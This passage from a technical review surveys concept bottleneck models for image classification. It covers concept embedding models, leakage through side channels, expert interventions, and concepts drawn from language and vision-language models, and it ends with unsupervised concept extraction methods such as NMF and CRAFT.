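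The paper's largest gains came on small artificial tasks and are less convincing. In one task, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The CEM scored 99.2 percent and the CBM 51.4 percent, about as good as guessing. But the two concepts completely determine the answer. The CBM failed because its predictor was linear, and no linear predictor can compute this rule from two yes-or-no values. A slightly larger, nonlinear predictor would have solved the task without vectors.

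The intervention results also depend on whether the concept list is complete. On the face task, correcting concepts helped the CEM far more than it helped ordinary CBMs. On CUB, where the list is complete, most of the ordinary CBMs gained more from correct interventions than the CEM did, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix.

When the researchers deliberately made wrong corrections, the CEM tolerated a few, while the ordinary CBMs quickly lost accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this as an advantage, since experts make mistakes. But *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model should respond less to corrections, right or wrong, if information bypasses its bottleneck. The CEM may therefore be resilient partly because its predictions depend less on the named concepts. The CEM's inventors similarly suggest that even the "wrong" vector still carries information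 about the bird's species.

### A path around the concepts

The other remedy for an incomplete concept list is to pass additional information alongside the concepts. A hybrid CBM adds unlabeled units to the bottleneck, which can represent whatever helps the task. Other designs add a side channel like the one Koh and colleagues had considered.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* compared several designs on shortened lists of concepts. Besides CUB, it used AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts. The researchers kept a tenth of the AwA2 concepts.

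| Model | Accuracy on CUB, a quarter of the concepts | Accuracy on AwA2, a tenth of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary CBM | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 60.6% | 67.1% |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 90.1% |

The probabilistic CBM (2023) also uses vectors but describes each one with a normal distribution, which shows how uncertain the model is about the concept. It builds on "present" and "absent" vectors that are the same for every input, which blocks information about anything not on the concept list. Its low accuracy suggests that the CEM does well because its vectors vary from picture to picture, and that longer vectors alone would not be enough.

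Hybrid CBMs recover the lost accuracy, but correcting their concept scores hardly changed their predictions in the 2022 experiments. The scores were about as accurate as those of other models, so a user would see a plausible list of concepts that had little effect on the answer.

Kalampalikis and colleagues designed their model, CREAM, to limit reliance on the side channel. CREAM splits the network's activation into one part for the concepts and another for the side channel. Training discourages heavy use of the side channel, and a separate measure estimates how much the predictions rely on it. The designer can also specify which concepts may affect which classes, so that "T-shirt" depends on "top" and not on every concept in the list. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that CREAM matches ordinary networks when concepts are missing.

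Researchers can switch off a side channel and measure how much accuracy the model loses, which is a practical advantage over a CEM. In a CEM, the additional information sits inside vectors named after concepts, where it is much harder to separate from the concepts.

### Choosing concepts and training for corrections

Every correction takes an expert's time, so it matters which concepts are corrected first. Koh and colleagues had chosen them at random. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared better ways to choose in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. The simplest is to start with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. For example, an expert would check "striped" with a score of 0.55 before "white throat" with a score of 0.95.

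On CUB, this rule halved the species error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random choice. The advantage was smaller when the expert corrected related attributes together, with the error halved after 7 of the 28 groups using the rule and 11 using random choice.

A concept can be uncertain without mattering to the answer. Another rule therefore computes how much the output probabilities would change if the concept were set to 0 or to 1, weighting each change by how likely that value is. This rule worked best on SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease images, although the improvement over random choice was smaller than on CUB. It runs the predictor about twice per concept, which takes little time compared with consulting a dermatologist.

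How a model was trained affected the results as much as the choice of concepts to correct. As in the original experiments, models with independently trained parts gained the most from corrections. On SkinCon, correcting concepts in models trained in other ways increased the average error, regardless of the rule used to choose them.

Corrections cannot make up for missing concepts. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on CUB but left it at about 29 percent on SkinCon. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, 13 percent of the answers were still wrong after every available correction.

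The perfect result on CUB depends heavily on how researchers prepare the labels. Because every bird gets the majority label of its species, all black terns are labeled as having black underparts, including those photographed with white ones. For such a bird, accurately correcting the model to "white" can lead it to the wrong species, while entering the false value "black" helps it. Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Researchers commonly enter 0 when an attribute is not visible, so a black wing outside the picture is recorded as not black. When Shin and colleagues applied this convention to photographs for which the model had every concept right, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

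Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, built the choice of concepts into training. Their intervention-aware model, IntCEM, is a CEM with an additional component that chooses which concept an expert should correct next. Each training step simulates a short session with an expert:

- The procedure first corrects a random quarter or so of the concepts, using the true labels.
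- The new component then chooses several more to correct, one at a time. It learns to imitate an ideal chooser that knows the right answer and always picks the concept whose correction would raise that answer's probability the most.
- The loss counts mistakes both before and after these additional corrections, and gives the later ones more weight. The weight is 1.1 to the power of the number of corrections, so after six corrections a mistake counts about 1.8 times as much as one at the start.

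Before any corrections, the IntCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on CUB (roughly 78 percent against 79 percent). With corrections, it did better than every other model tested. After many corrections, an IntCEM corrected on randomly chosen concepts overtook a CEM corrected on concepts picked by the ideal chooser. Most of the benefit must therefore come from how the model learns to use corrections rather than from which concepts are chosen.

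The training also made the model more responsive to malicious corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in it than in CBMs or CEMs, and suggest that this may be a healthy by-product of richer vectors. That suggestion is hard to accept if the scores are meant to explain the prediction, but leakage matters less if the aim is only for an expert working with the model to reach the right answer.

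### Spreading one correction to related concepts

If a birder tells a standard CBM that a bird is mostly yellow, the model does not revise its score for "yellow crown". An autoregressive CBM from 2022 can revise it because it predicts concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and all earlier concepts, but predicting them one at a time is slow. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method.

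Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of all the concepts, where a concept's logit is its score before conversion to a probability. The distribution has a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. When an expert corrects concept 1, the standard formula for a normal distribution gives the new mean for concept 2:

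new μ₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) × (corrected logit − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the original means, Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first logit and Σ₂₁ is the covariance of the two.

Take two concepts, "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown", whose logits both have mean −1 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. With variances of 1, the covariance is also 0.8. The model considers both concepts unlikely, since a logit of −1 corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The birder corrects "mostly yellow", and its logit goes to 2. The mean for "yellow crown" becomes

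−1 + 0.8 × (2 − (−1)) = −1 + 2.4 = 1.4

A logit of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.80, so one correction has reversed the model's predictions for both concepts. The variance of the second logit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the correlation were zero, the correction would not have changed the prediction for "yellow crown".

The result depends on how far a correction moves the first logit. When an expert marked a concept as present, Koh and colleagues had set its logit to a fixed high value from the training data. If that value were 2 and the model had already predicted 2.5, confirming the concept would lower its logit by 0.5 and make related concepts less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead always move the logit in the direction of the expert's answer, and only as far as the edge of the model's 99 percent confidence range. In the earlier example, the first logit would stop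 at about 1.58, and the second would rise to 1.06.

Before any corrections, the stochastic CBM correctly identified 69.9 percent of CUB birds, compared with 67.7 percent for a CBM without links between concepts. It gained more than the other models from the first few corrections, which matter most in practice. The autoregressive CBM caught up only when the expert had corrected nearly every concept, and it took about 15 times as long to make predictions.

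Two features of the comparison favour the stochastic CBM. Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained the CEM without its random interventions, so that no model was trained on corrections, and this probably explains part of the CEM's weak response to them. CUB's majority-vote labels also make a species' attributes vary together more strictly than they do in real birds, so one attribute predicts the others unusually well. However, the stochastic CBM also did well on everyday photographs whose concept labels came from CLIP rather than a majority vote.

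The covariance table grows with the square of the number of concepts. The longest list the researchers tried, with 892 concepts, needs nearly 800,000 entries. Later work on the design includes *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Experts' corrections could be most useful when a picture differs from the training data. A radiologist may still recognise bone spurs in an X-ray that is too grainy for the model. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found that the most accurate concept models make poor use of such corrections.

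Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to test pictures and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones, because its predictor received the same zeros and ones in both cases. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy pictures. Setting a concept's probability *p* to 1 selects its "present" vector, but the encoder computed that vector from the noisy picture, so the noise still affects all the other information it carries. Side channels have the same fault, which the researchers call leakage poisoning.

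Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a constant part, which represents what the concept generally means for the task, and a residual, which depends on the picture. The model multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H is the entropy of the concept's probability p, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. The residual disappears at p = 0.5, where the entropy is 1, and about half of it remains at p = 0.9, where the entropy is 0.47. This works because the models were noticeably less certain about concepts in noisy pictures.

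On clean pictures with the shortened CUB list, MixCEM and the CEM were both about 74.5 percent accurate. With specks on 5 percent of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM scored 29.7 percent and the CEM 24.1 percent, so both needed an expert's corrections. The researchers' minimum standard was that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. MixCEM met this standard on most of the noisy datasets, while the other models designed for incomplete lists usually did not. MixCEM was also more accurate than an IntCEM when the training pictures had misleading backgrounds. The difference was more than 10 percentage points with a shortened list and every concept corrected.

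MixCEM does not always regain the accuracy it has on clean images, and it cannot help much when an image is so poor that even the expert cannot recognise the concepts.

### Experts who make mistakes

In nearly all of these experiments, as in the original ones, the simulated expert is never wrong. The expert also has to notice which scores need correcting. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions.

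For each concept, their model can answer "present" or "absent", or defer the question to a person. It can also defer the final answer. Training penalises the model's own mistakes, the person's mistakes on deferred questions, and each deferral, with the designer setting the penalty for deferring. The model should therefore learn to defer only when the person's higher chance of being right outweighs that penalty.

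Deferring to a person clearly helped on everyday photographs, where the listed 16 concepts were not enough to tell a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring, the combined system classified 98.4 percent of the pictures correctly, and the model decided about 82 percent of all the pictures itself. When the model could defer only on concepts, accuracy was 90.7 percent, even though the simulated person never got a concept wrong. The list was incomplete, so the person also had to be able to give the final answer.

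On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person who always knew the species but sometimes misjudged attributes, with errors based on the uncertainty that the original labellers had recorded. Letting the model defer concepts to this person brought no measurable gain over letting it defer only the species. The model could still identify hard concepts. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, it deferred 5 of the 112 concepts, including the colour of the covered underparts, and the person's answers corrected its prediction even though some of them were wrong.

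The method treats concepts as independent, so a person's answer about one concept does not change the predictions for related concepts, whereas in a stochastic CBM it does. It also applies the same penalty for asking a person about a wing as for asking for a full identification, although the wing question is usually easier. It learns when to defer from one person's recorded answers, so a hospital would probably have to collect new answers and retrain the model for each doctor.

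## Language and vision-language models as sources of concepts, 2022–2026

Building a concept bottleneck model (CBM) requires choosing a set of concepts and finding a way to recognise each one in an input. Knab and colleagues call the choice of concepts "concept semantics" and the recognition "concept grounding". People did both for the original CBM. From 2022, researchers increasingly used language models such as GPT-3 to choose the concepts and vision-language models such as CLIP to recognise them.

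### One space for images and phrases

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which both output lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture's embedding ends up close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A program can then measure how close any photograph is to any phrase by comparing their embeddings.

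The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose that a photograph of a zebra has the embedding (3, 4), "stripes" has (4, 3) and "a wheel" has (4, −3). All three have length 5, so the similarities are

- for "stripes", (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- for "a wheel", (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so similarity scores between pictures and phrases cluster near zero. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, count a phrase as present in a dataset if its five best-matching pictures average at least about 0.25 to 0.28. Such scores can rank pictures by how well they fit a phrase, but they are not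 probabilities that the concept is present.

### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided labelling every training picture by adding a bottleneck to a network that was already trained:

1. They build a concept bank with one direction *v* per concept. One way is to train a linear classifier on 50 pairs of pictures with and without the concept, as in TCAV. These pictures can come from another dataset. If the network is CLIP's own image encoder, the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the direction, and nobody has to collect pictures.
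2. They project each activation *a* onto every direction, which gives the concept scores: score = (a · v) / |v|².
3. They train a linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest.
4. Optionally, they add a residual, a second linear classifier that receives the whole activation and corrects the errors that remain. The concept part stays fixed while the residual learns.

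Yuksekgonul and colleagues got the phrases by looking up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs that show 10 and 100 kinds of everyday things.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Bottleneck from labelled pictures | 77.7% | 52.0% |
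| Bottleneck from CLIP phrases | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| CLIP phrases and residual | 87.4% | 69.1% |

The phrases did better than the labelled pictures, but the phrase lists were also longer (206 and 527 phrases, against 170 labelled concepts), which may explain part of the gain.

For medical concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues still used labelled images, because CLIP is unreliable on specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. With only eight concepts, their model separated benign from malignant skin lesions almost as well as the original network, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.947 against 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was wider on a second collection of skin images, at 0.736 against 0.821, although they describe both results as matching the original network.

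The residual recovers accuracy but makes the model harder to control. In one experiment, all the training pictures of tables also contained a dog, and the test pictures did not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.0 percent without the residual, but only from 65.7 to 71.3 percent with the residual, which could still respond to concepts such as the dog.

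### One photograph through the label-free pipeline

ConceptNet contains little about unusual classes, and CLIP phrases worked as directions only in CLIP's own space. Oikarinen and colleagues removed both limits. They asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, things commonly seen near it and broader categories it belongs to. When they used ConceptNet instead of GPT-3 in the same pipeline, accuracy on the bird dataset CUB fell from 74.3 percent to 2.2 percent, because ConceptNet had nothing on species such as the groove-billed ani.

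GPT-3's raw lists need cleaning. For CIFAR-10 it proposed 177 concepts, and the filters removed 35:

- 3 were longer than 30 characters, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)".
- 10 were too close to a class name, such as "a car" for the class "automobile".
- 10 nearly repeated another concept, such as "4 wheels" and "four wheels".
- 7 hardly appeared in the training pictures according to CLIP, such as "a mechanic".
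- 5 were concepts that the new layer could not learn to detect well, such as "a coffee mug".

The filters barely affect accuracy, but they make the explanations less circular. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

The next step ties the remaining concepts to the network. CLIP scores every training picture for every concept, and a new linear layer on top of the network learns to imitate those scores. For each concept, let *p* be the list of CLIP's scores over all training pictures and *q* the list of the new layer's scores, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

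similarity = cosine(q³, p³)

where each number is cubed separately. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so the pictures that show the concept most clearly count the most. If the similarity for a concept stays below 0.45 on pictures held back from training, the concept goes, which is the last of the five filters. Once the layer has learned, the model no longer needs CLIP. A sparse linear predictor then learns to classify from the concept scores, using 25 to 35 concepts per class.

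Oikarinen and colleagues describe a photograph of a strainer from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The original network turns the photograph into an activation of 2,048 numbers, and the new layer turns these into 4,505 concept scores. The score for "a hat" is 2.70, meaning 2.7 standard deviations above its average. The linear predictor then computes its highest logit for "poke bonnet", a type of hat. A person who looks at the largest contributions can see what went wrong and set the score for "a hat" to 0, and the model then predicts "strainer". Because the scores are standardised, a score of 0 means that the score is average, not that the photograph contains no hat.

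| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary network, sparse final layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

Oikarinen and colleagues' model was the first concept bottleneck model (CBM) to work at the scale of ImageNet, and it was two to five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. When they ran GPT-3 again and rebuilt the model from the new list of concepts, accuracy hardly changed. But the concepts and weights behind a given answer could be quite different, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

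### Choosing from a large supply of phrases

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, collected many more candidates. Their method, LaBo, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, at a cost of about 20 cents per class, or roughly $40 for all 200 species in CUB. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a program strips out the class names. LaBo then picks 50 phrases per class by maximising

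α × (total discriminability) + β × (total coverage)

where α and β set how much each part counts.

Discriminability is high for a phrase that fits only a few classes. LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP similarity to the training pictures of each class, converts the averages into shares *s* that add up to 1, and computes the sum of s × ln s. With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal shares give −0.69, so a phrase that favours one class scores higher. Coverage adds up each candidate's similarity to the nearest phrase already chosen, which keeps the list from filling up with 50 variations on "black wings". The program adds one phrase at a time, choosing the one that most increases the combined score.

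LaBo uses the CLIP similarities as concept scores, and its linear predictor starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases chosen for it. That helps most when training examples are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4 percent accuracy over 11 datasets, versus 51.7 percent for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. The two were about equal with four images per class, and LaBo was slightly behind with the full training sets (85.7 versus 87.4 percent).

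The phrases themselves are less impressive. One of the top three for the Arctic tern is about where the bird breeds, which no photograph can show. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten pictures CLIP ranked highest for a phrase and asked which ones it described. On average over the datasets, people picked only 14 percent. When the pictures came from the class the phrase was meant to describe, they picked 24 percent. Blurry CIFAR pictures account for some of this, but the low rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the concepts as largely factual.

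Choosing phrases at random instead of with LaBo's formula raised the figure from 14 to 22.5 percent but lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues think the formula favours more specific phrases, which CLIP is worse at matching to pictures. It may also favour phrases that CLIP associates with a class for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

LaBo scores each phrase separately, so "dog", "puppy" and "retriever" can all score high for the same picture. In SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, words compete to explain the picture. It writes an image embedding *z* as a weighted sum of word embeddings by choosing the weights *w* that minimise

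|Cw − z|² + 2λ × (sum of the weights), with no weight below zero

The columns of *C* are the embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of a large web dataset. The first term measures how much of the embedding the words do not reproduce. The second penalizes each additional word, so most weights are exactly zero and typically only 5 to 20 words remain for each picture. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most words, such as "tiger", have no clear opposite. Before fitting the weights, they also subtract the average image embedding and the average word embedding to reduce the gap between CLIP's image and text regions.

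SpLiCE needs no task-specific list of concepts and no training, which makes it useful for inspecting data. It linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues then found purple flowers in nearly half of the butterfly pictures they checked. Removing the words for glasses from its representations of celebrity pictures cut accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 percent, while accuracy on gender fell by only one point. Rocchi-Henry and colleagues regard SpLiCE mainly as a way of interpreting CLIP. Unlike SpLiCE, discover-then-name models learn their directions from the data and then match them to words. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines the two approaches. It extracts concepts from a network's activations, uses multimodal models to describe and score them, and trains a classifier on a sparse sum of the chosen concepts.

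SpLiCE's words leave out much of the CLIP embedding. Its reconstructions were often no closer to the original than those built from random directions, although they were much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the loss to CLIP encoding information without meaning, such as noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy substantially. The embeddings evidently held information about birds such as the red-breasted merganser that common one- and two-word phrases could not express.

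### Machine labels against expert labels

A CLIP score applies to a picture as a whole and does not locate the concept. VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced in 2024, therefore uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases as queries. Given a phrase such as "a red head", the detector draws boxes around possible matches, and the method discards the low-quality ones. The rest become yes-or-no labels for training the encoder. The method can also cut out the boxed regions and train on those, so that the encoder relies less on the background. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), VLG-CBM reaches 75.8 percent accuracy on CUB with an average of only five concepts per class.

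Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether concept labels from foundation models can replace an expert's. They gave every model the list of concepts that human annotators had used, so that any differences came from how the models recognised concepts, not from which concepts they chose. The datasets were CUB, CelebA (celebrity faces, where the model predicts gender) and Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes, where the model detects a red pill-shaped object).

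The table gives precision, the share of the machine's labels that were right, followed by recall, the share of the human labels it recovered. LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures, answered whether each concept was present.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

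The detector did very well on birds but no better than CLIP on faces. All three did badly on Shapes3D, whose concepts are plain colours and shapes that must have appeared in their training data. Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' artificial look caused the poor results.

They then trained a CBM with each method and compared the quality of its answers (F1 score) with the quality of its concept scores (AUC).

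| Model | Shapes3D: answers / concepts | CelebA: answers / concepts | CUB: answers / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CelebA, the three models with machine labels had higher task accuracy than the ordinary CBM but much worse concept scores. On CUB, the label-free CBM nearly matched the ordinary CBM's task accuracy. Task accuracy alone, which is the figure that papers on these models mostly report, would not have shown the difference in concept scores.

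Many of the AUC figures are far below 0.5, which would normally mean that pictures lacking a concept score higher than pictures showing it. That is hard to believe as an average over 112 bird attributes, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The large gap between human and machine labels is more trustworthy than the individual values, especially as it agrees with the separate check of the labels.

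Leakage helps explain how poor concepts can produce good answers. Debole and colleagues took the concepts least related to the answer and compared how well a simple classifier could predict the answer from the concepts' true labels and from the model's scores for them. If the scores do better, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on Shapes3D was 0.64 for the label-free CBM and 0.81 for LaBo, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary CBM. On CUB, measured leakage was almost zero in the models with machine labels, but the test may be unable to detect it there because CUB's true labels identify the species so well that a model's scores could hardly do better.

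Another likely cause of LaBo's sharp drop in accuracy on CUB is that it had only 112 phrases here, compared with 10,000 in its original test, where it was 81.9 percent accurate. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the several hundred numbers in a CLIP embedding, so the scores for 10,000 varied phrases can preserve nearly all the information in it. Debole and colleagues suggest that long lists improve accuracy even when the concepts mean little, which fits other researchers' results with random concepts.

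Their labelling models were small or old even for 2025, and they expect larger ones might do better at a higher cost. They also suggest asking people to label only the concepts the models label worst. That would help with concepts a model fails to recognise, but someone first has to identify them, and systematic labelling errors can be hard to notice.

### Captions and shorter lists

Cagliyan and colleagues dropped the concept list. In their caption bottleneck model, a vision-language model describes each picture, usually in five captions, following a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. A program replaces class names and broader category names with neutral words. A separate language model, RoBERTa, then learns to classify the picture from the captions alone.

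The caption model reached 96.4 percent on CIFAR-10, 76.9 percent on CUB and 73.9 percent on ImageNet, so turning a picture into words now loses much less of the information needed to classify it. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) summarises the older view that this loss was too large for accurate classification. The loss is still visible on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, where the model scored 84.2 percent and several image-based CBMs scored between 94 and 99 percent.

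Cagliyan and colleagues measured how much a phrase matters by deleting it from a caption and recording how far the logit of the right class fell. They also tested corrections on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. On CUB, adding the most important phrase for the true class to each caption raised accuracy from 41.7 to 55.5 percent. This is a lenient test, because choosing the phrase requires knowing the right class, and the phrase may not describe the particular bird.

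Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage because the classifier never receives the picture. This claim is too strong, since the captioning model may recognise the species and its wording may reflect that, even if a program later removes the name. The classifier is also a large network rather than a short sum of concept scores, so a person can read everything it receives but cannot see how it reaches its answer.

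AnyBottle, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), keeps the list and makes it much shorter. It starts with a large pool of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier, the teacher, trained on the same network's activations. It then builds up a small bottleneck in rounds:

1. It finds the inputs on which the current bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. It looks for parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and shortlists the concepts that are active there.
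3. It adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrains the predictor.

When the list is complete, a final round of training cuts it off at random lengths so that the predictor learns to work with only the first few concepts. The predictor can then use a handful of concepts for an easy picture and more for a hard one. On six image datasets and two text datasets, AnyBottle stayed close to the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no labels. It also works without CLIP, which makes it easier to use for text or specialised pictures.

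Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last, when often only a few dozen remain. That is few enough for an automated system to test each name, for instance by editing pictures to see whether a concept responds to colour or shape. They still want a person to review the result, because the predictor may rely on a correctly named concept that only happens to accompany the right answer, such as a background.

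## Finding concepts without labels, 2019–2025

AnyBottle builds its bottleneck from concepts that nobody listed or labelled beforehand. Several kinds of method can find such concepts, and Rocchi and colleagues show that most of them solve the same problem. Take a set of inputs, record the network's activation for each one at a chosen layer, and stack the activations as the rows of a table *A*. Then look for two other tables, *Z* and *D*, whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

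A ≈ ZD

Each row of *D* is a concept direction. Each row of *Z* lists the method's concept scores for one input, which are the strengths of every concept in that input. The method represents every activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, an approach called dictionary learning.

The equation alone has too many solutions. Mixing the directions in *D* gives a different set of concepts, and adjusting the strengths in *Z* to match leaves the product unchanged. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which largely determines what sort of concept it finds.

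### How the constraints differ

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and stripes contribute (2, 1) to it while grass contributes (1, 3). A photograph of a zebra standing on grass then has the activation (3, 4).

- ACE sorts inputs into clusters, so each input can have only one concept. The squared distance from (3, 4) is 10 to "stripes" and 5 to "grass". ACE would file the photograph under "grass" and lose the stripes.
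- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to each other. The dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 3) is 5, not 0, so PCA cannot have both in its dictionary. It also allows negative strengths, and few people could say what "minus 0.7 grass" looks like.
- Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in *Z* or *D*. It can describe the photograph as 1 × stripes + 1 × grass, which is exactly right.
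- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the strengths with a small network and lets only a few of them differ from zero.

ICE (invertible concept-based explanation), which came between ACE and the later NMF work, is harder to classify. Rocchi and colleagues group it with methods that keep concept directions at right angles, but other researchers describe versions that use either PCA or NMF.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared three of these constraints on the last layer before the output in three image classifiers. The results for one of them, ResNet50, were typical:

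| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Strengths equal to zero | Change in directions between data samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Clustering, as in ACE | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA had the lowest error because it provably minimizes error for a given number of directions. But it captures only what varies between inputs, so it may miss the concept "dog's head" if every photograph of a dog shows one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which this layer never produces.

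Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise because its error was close to PCA's, but it used fewer concepts per picture and gave more consistent directions. None of these measures tests whether people understand the concepts, so for that the team relies on earlier studies with people, including its own work on CRAFT.

### CRAFT, from crops to heat maps

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) built a full explanation method, CRAFT, on NMF. To explain the class "chain saw", CRAFT takes the pictures the network classifies as chain saws, including the ones it gets wrong, because using only correct answers would hide the network's mistakes.

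CRAFT cuts random rectangles out of these images and enlarges them to the network's normal input size. ACE had cut out irregular segments and filled the space around them with a uniform value, which may have distorted the activations. Rectangular crops are less likely to do this because most modern networks are trained on cropped images.

The method then averages each crop's activation over all positions, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom count as the same concept. NMF splits the averaged activations into *Z* and *D*, and people interpret each concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

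Some concepts make no sense to people. Fel and colleagues say this happens because a classifier gradually merges the activations of a class towards its final layer, which can blend several concepts into one. CRAFT therefore takes the 10 percent of crops in which the puzzling concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer and runs NMF again. This recursion splits the concept into sub-concepts.

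In a test of recursively splitting concepts into sub-concepts, 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Experts were right 70 percent of the time with the original concepts and 75 percent with sub-concepts. The others improved from 61 to 67 percent, and only their gain was statistically significant. When participants had to choose which of two groups a crop fitted better, about three quarters chose the sub-concept over its parent. The recursion seems to help slightly.

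To measure how much a concept matters, CRAFT borrows the Sobol index from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and lets the rest of the network compute its output. After many repetitions, the index for a concept is

(average variance of the output when only this concept's number varies) / (variance of the output when all of them vary)

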